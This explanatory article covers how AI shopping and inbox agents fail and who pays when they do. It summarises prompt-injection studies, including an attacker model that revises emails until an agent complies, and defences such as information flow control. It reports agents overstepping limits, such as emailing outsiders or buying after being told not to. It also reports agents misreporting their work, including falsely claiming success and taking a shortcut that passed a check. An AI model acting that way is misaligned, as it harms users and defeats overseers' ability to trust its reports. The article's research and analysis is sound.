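The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only when two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't show they always do. An agent that can ask the head of department, consult an approval record or check with its user may be able to tell the situations apart.

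Their experiments are also less decisive than they appear from the headline numbers. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in whether the sender claimed an authority to direct the agent. Two of Meta's filters could barely distinguish the two versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had deliberately left out the features these filters detect, so the result mainly confirms that such filters can't judge authority.

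Agents also replied to the same emails when the user had asked only for a summary. An agent running on the older model LLaMA 3.3 replied to 50% of the emails without the false claim and 54% of those with it. A version that Meta had trained to resist injection did worse, replying to 85% and 88%. The false claim made little difference, so the main problem was that both agents did more than the user had asked, even when nobody was trying to deceive them.

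Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, did much better against the original emails, sending an unauthorised email in fewer than 1% of cases. But when a second copy of the model played the attacker and could revise its emails over as many as 45 attempts, the agent sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of 150 cases. Any unauthorised email counted as a success for the attacker, even a harmless acknowledgement, so this figure doesn't measure how often the agent caused serious damage.

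Some defences restrict what a text can make an agent do, so they don't have to work out whether the text is honest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection deterministically, through fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. In this kind of system, software outside the model records where each piece of information came from, and anything derived from an untrusted source stays untrusted. A rule can then forbid untrusted information from deciding a risky action, such as where to send money. Under that rule, the agent can't pay an account number that appears only in an email from an untrusted source, however persuasive the email is.

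This is a good reply for actions that outside text should never control. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that the same rule also blocks the refund when the approval is real. The agent could ask the user in each such case, but users who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. Companies therefore combine several protections. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft also hardens the agent's standing instructions, marks untrusted text and runs detection tools.

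Shopping poses another difficulty because the agent has to let untrusted text influence its choice. A rule can limit purchases to REI and Brooks's own website, and a card can enforce the $140 cap, but neither stops a dishonest product page from steering the agent towards one permitted pair over another. Information flow control could prevent that only by keeping the agent from using most of what the user wanted it to read. Well-designed systems will probably prevent the theft of money and passwords long before they prevent this kind of steering.

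The dispute is partly about what "solved" means. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which shows that a model can defeat a demanding set of known attacks. The proof concerns cases where the necessary evidence isn't available, and better training can't supply it. OpenAI moved closer to the critics' position in December 2025, when it acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. A user's risk depends heavily on the task. An agent buying one item from a named shop has little reason to take orders from anyone but the user, while an agent that manages an inbox has to respond to other people's requests all day.

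### Telling an attack from a mistake

When an agent orders the wrong shoes, the user usually can't tell why from the order alone. The agent may have made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions, or cheated by cutting a corner and reporting success. The cause affects what else the user needs to check.

| Cause | How it could lead to the wrong shoes | What else may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The agent misread the width | Other orders that need the same detail |
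| Cheating | The agent couldn't find the right pair and claimed that it had | Anything else in the report |
| Hijacking | Text on a page steered the agent to an attacker's product | Any account the agent could use |

Agents often make false reports without an attacker's involvement, as Yang and colleagues found with coding agents. Newer models are more honest. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Sonnet 4.6's. But even 4.6% is far above the 0.1% chance of hijacking in the earlier illustration. When a user catches an agent in a false statement, the agent itself is usually a more likely cause than an attacker.

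Agents can also do what an attacker would want when nobody is attacking. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email made two requests. The agent had permission for one, such as updating a project tracker, but the other meant writing to someone outside the organisation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. To the user, such a message would look much like the work of a hijacked agent.

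When the user's instructions included a sentence saying that outside messages needed the user's approval, the rate fell sharply, to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. In a separate test, agents overstepped less after they had seen earlier examples of the requests they were supposed to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of out-of-scope requests without these examples and 7% with them, though the improvement was smaller for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. However, an attacker who can influence the earlier requests may teach the agent that its authority is broader than it is.

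A trace of the agent's actions can sometimes be used to distinguish a hijacking from an ordinary mistake, for example if the agent's behaviour changes abruptly after it opens a particular page. But many users won't be able to interpret the trace, and an attack that stays close to the task may not produce an abrupt change. The cautious response to an unexplained payment or message is to stop the agent and disconnect its accounts before looking for the cause, since a hijacked agent may still be working for the attacker and an ordinary mistake can usually wait an hour to be fixed.

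## Safeguards and redress when the user misses an error

Disconnecting an agent limits further damage, but it doesn't cancel an order or refund the money. Whether the user can recover a loss depends partly on who was responsible for preventing the mistake. Researchers and companies disagree about how much of that responsibility the user should bear, and lawmakers wrote most payment rules before AI agents could make purchases.

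### How much should rest on the user

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before taking consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, quotes this promise as an example of what is wrong with current thinking about oversight.

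Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time to matter. Intervention depends on the other three. In the products they have observed, builders concentrate on intervention, partly because it is easier to add a confirmation prompt than to design a usable account of the agent's work. Users may then be blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. Passi and Singh call these users "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Elish's term, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

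One example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology lab that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. An agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

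The lab's lead researcher also described an error that can occur when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible. He knew to look for this because he understood the experiment. If a correct-looking answer can fool specialists who designed the task, a shopper glancing at a phone is a poor final safeguard.

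Writing better instructions doesn't fully solve the problem either. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in the prompt. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, but to write a detailed one, the scientists could end up doing so much of the thinking that the agent had little left to contribute. A user who lists every condition for a pair of shoes faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

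Passi and Singh therefore want those who build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility. Builders could let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Deployers could insist on access to the agent's logs, decide in advance what counts as an incident, and give overseers the time, training and authority to stop an agent.

The lab cases show convincingly how a good result can keep people from noticing an error, but they come from one specialised setting and don't show how often this happens. The recommendations also fit workplaces better than homes. Someone using Muse to book a holiday has no employer to train them or negotiate access to Meta's logs. For consumers, the agent's provider, the shop, the bank or a regulator would have to take on the deployer's share of the work, and Passi and Singh don't work out how to divide it.

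Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge warned that supervisors of automation become less skilled and less attentive, and they apply this warning to AI agents. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve.

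Proposed remedies include having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and planting known errors to check whether anyone notices. Others, such as rotating staff and dividing long tasks into shifts, suit a company but not a person using a shopping agent on their own. A provider could plant a harmless false request among a user's real ones, although people might resent being tested by a product they pay for.

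Their position paper draws on other people's experiments. Research on complacency supports its claim about attention, but lost skill matters less for errands. The feedback loop is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened. Passi also co-wrote the Data & Society report and the interview study of software developers, so the three works are not independent support for the same view.

The case for keeping the user central starts with preferences that only the user knows. A bank or regulator can't tell, for example, whether a traveller would mind a nine-hour layover in Newark. Google makes this argument in its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets agents pay on people's behalf. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* states that the user "must always be the ultimate authority". On this view, if users miss errors, designers should give them clearer information and better controls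 instead of moving the decision elsewhere.

Another reason to keep the user in charge is that the companies that could decide instead have interests of their own. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that OpenAI takes no cut of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet at launch. But a platform that earned money from merchants would have a conflict of interest that its users couldn't see, and Meta's planned commissions from Muse carry that risk. Giving such a company more discretion to protect users could leave them worse off.

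Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the case for better tools, but they object that explanations require attention, which using agents wears down, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust an agent too much. The Microsoft experiment gives their objection some support, since its redesigned trace didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Users can have the final say over what they want without having to detect every departure from it. A duplicate order or a payment to a stranger is wrong whatever the user's tastes, and the provider, shop and bank are often better placed to catch it. Only the traveller can judge whether the stop in Newark is acceptable, so the interface has to ask them the right question. Companies that emphasise user control have a reason to blur this distinction, because it is easier to hold users responsible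 if they are always in control.

### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The EU's AI Act puts a version of shared oversight into law. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. The article requires that overseers be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
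- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Under a separate article, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Passi and Singh recommend a similar division of work.

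Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, but it is hard to turn into a legal test. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), there is no clear standard for judging whether overseers recognise their own automation bias or whether oversight is effective. A company could warn people about over-reliance and find that they approve requests as quickly as before.

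Article 14 generally doesn't apply to consumer agents because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Buying shoes and managing a personal inbox aren't among the Act's high-risk uses. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act would therefore treat an employer that had an agent rank job applicants differently from someone using Muse to plan a ski weekend.

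Even high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the deadline as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, standards bodies had published only one of them, on quality management.

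### How a payment mandate works

European and American shoppers therefore depend mostly on consumer law and payment systems. Signed payment mandates are meant to improve the payment systems. Google announced AP2, a protocol that uses these mandates, in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the authorisation between two signed documents. The Checkout Mandate tells the shop what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate tells the payment firms what it may pay. Suppose the user is present when an agent orders running shoes from REI, and that every company involved supports AP2:

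1. The agent fills a cart. REI signs a description of the order, which commits it to the items and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software and not on a language model.
3. The user reads the order there and confirms it, for example with a fingerprint. The software then signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's card details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token, a limited substitute for the card number.
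5. The agent gives REI the token and the Checkout Mandate. REI compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
6. REI's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this order. REI and the processor then send back signed receipts.

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the signed order, connects the two mandates. Changing anything in the order, even the width of the shoes, would change the code. The Payment Mandate includes the hash, so payment firms can confirm which order they are paying for without seeing the list of items.

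If the user wants the agent to buy while they are away, the agent first restates what it understands the user to want. The user then signs "open" mandates that set limits, such as a $140 maximum, instead of approving a finished order. When the agent finds a match, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key.

| Who | What they see | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The finished order, or the limits for a later one | Whether it is what they want |
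| Shop | The order and any limits on what the agent may buy | That the order matches its own cart and the limits |
| Payment firms | The amount, payment method, hash and any payment limits | That the payment is permitted and belongs to the order |

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the request can also require the agent to bring the user back to confirm.

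These checks could have stopped the order of wide shoes described earlier. If the open mandate had included "standard width" in a form REI's software could test, REI would have had to reject the wide pair. But each type of limit needs a defined format and a rule for checking it, and both are much easier to write for a price than for "no awkward layovers". AP2 also doesn't cover how the agent turns the user's words into limits. If the agent leaves out the width and the user doesn't notice, the wide shoes will pass every check.

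In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hash, check the signatures and limits, and match the receipts to the mandates. If everything agrees, the record can serve as evidence of what each party saw. This is useful when a shop has changed the order after approval or an agent has exceeded a signed limit.

A signed approval can also count against the user. Someone who approved the REI order without noticing the word "wide" has signed for wide shoes. The record can show that the word was on the screen, but not that anyone read it. AP2 also lets the agent's provider hold the signing key. In that case, the signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the user's complaint is against that provider.

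### Authorised but wrong

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (August 2026), Aashis Luitel described a gap in these records. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

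One reason is that the user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid access token and completes the sale, but only the agent's provider has the instruction "do not buy". Luitel proposes a signed record that links the user, the agent and the task, and sets limits that other companies check before each action. For the shirt, the record could let the agent search for 15 minutes but not buy anything.

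The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST, the US standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify what a user had delegated. Fortune reports that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect the agent's provider, the shop and the payment service.

Better records could settle the shirt case, where the agent disobeyed a clear instruction, but not Wagman's example of a $5,000 family holiday. In that example, the agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered. If nobody wrote down how far from the beach was too far, even a perfect record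 of the instruction wouldn't show who was at fault.

Wagman wants mandates to include priorities and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition is easy to check and would have prevented the flight booking. The preference about the beach is harder to specify beforehand, since people often discover such preferences only when they see a bad result. Wagman would therefore also decide in advance who pays for a loss, perhaps whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense.

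Card companies did something similar when chip cards arrived, making whichever party hadn't adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This is a good precedent for errors that an obvious safeguard, such as checking a signed limit, would have prevented. It would be harder to apply when a user's vague request and an agent's poor guess both contributed to the mistake.

### Cancelling and returning the order

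The quickest remedy for the wide shoes and unwanted socks is for the user to stop the agent from acting on the order again, then ask the shop to cancel it before it ships. This can be done without deciding who was at fault. American law gives online shoppers no general right to cancel an order just because they changed their mind, so cancellation depends on the shop's policy.

If the parcel has already shipped, the user can try to return it. Wagman reports that OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants, so a ChatGPT Wallet customer would normally contact the merchant. In the EU, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. This right should still apply when an agent made a bad choice, although the buyer may have to pay for return postage. It doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms booked for particular dates,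 where a mistake is likely to cost much more than ordering the wrong pair of shoes.

Steele reports that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms. It is unclear whether a shop could use such a ban to refuse a return it would otherwise accept.

### What payment law counts as authorised

If the shop refuses a refund, the user can ask their bank or card issuer to reverse the charge. The strongest claim would be that the payment was unauthorised, but the law defines that term more narrowly than most shoppers would.

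In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable for others to think the person had permission.

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers, has a similar definition. But it generally excludes payments by someone the customer gave the card or login to, until the customer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. So a customer who has trouble with an agent that can use their debit card should tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent.

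Both rules refer to a person, but an agent is software. A court could treat its purchases as the user's own or compare the agent to someone who borrowed the card. Neither approach helps the user much when an agent with permission to buy shoes picks the wrong width. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, chief executive of Nametag, who says that banks see such purchases as the customer's responsibility. That is a reasonable reading of the rules, though his company sells identity checks.

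In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with their bank. If the customer denies consenting, the bank must show that it authenticated the payment, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough alone. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. But consent concerns the payment rather than the purchase, so paying REI $140 for the wrong shoes would probably still count as authorised.

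The directive also allows refunds for some authorised payments made through a merchant, but only if the customer did not agree to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. This might help someone whose agent had open-ended permission to pay and accepted an unreasonably high price, but not someone whose agent bought the wrong item at an ordinary price.

| What happened | Likely treatment of the payment |
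|---|---|
| The user approved an order that showed wide shoes | Authorised |
| The agent bought wide shoes while the user was away, within their spending limit | Probably authorised |
| The user said not to buy, but the agent used a saved card | Unclear, because the user withheld permission but had given the agent the means to pay |
| Hidden text on a web page made the agent buy something | Unclear, though the user can argue that a stranger caused the payment |
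| A thief used the user's account to instruct the agent | Usually unauthorised |

### Disputing the charge and complaining to the provider

American credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. They need to write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The claim would be strong if REI had sent boots, but REI sent what the agent ordered. It will probably argue that it delivered as agreed, and the order page will support that argument.

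Card networks haven't promised a separate process for handling agents' mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa would apply essentially its usual rules. Visa's Jack Forestell summarised them as two questions: whether the consumer really intended to make the purchase, and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He didn't rule out a different approach in some cases. For the shoes, the answer to the first question depends on whether "the purchase" means a pair of running shoes or this particular pair.

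American Express may offer more than other card providers. Kiplinger describes it as the only one that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Anyone choosing a card for this reason should check which agents and mistakes its terms cover, and whether the customer must first try to return the item.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase and keeps a card's existing protections "for eligible disputes". That preserves the customer's rights against the card issuer, but it isn't a promise to pay for a dot's mistakes. The security check may even make a dispute harder to win, because a customer who reviewed the items and total and then used Face ID will struggle to argue that they didn't authorise the payment.

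The user can still complain to the agent's provider, the company most directly responsible if its model misread "standard width". It is much less certain that the provider has to compensate the user. Wagman points out that the loss could fall on the user for a vague instruction, the provider for misreading it, the merchant for steering the agent to worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, or the payment company. No rule currently determines which of them bears the loss.

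A good complaint would include the original instruction, the order page and the agent's report, which gave the wrong price. Without the instruction, the user can't show that the agent did anything wrong, because REI's record contains only an order for wide shoes. The user should save a copy of the instruction before disconnecting the agent or deleting the conversation, since the provider may have the only other copy.
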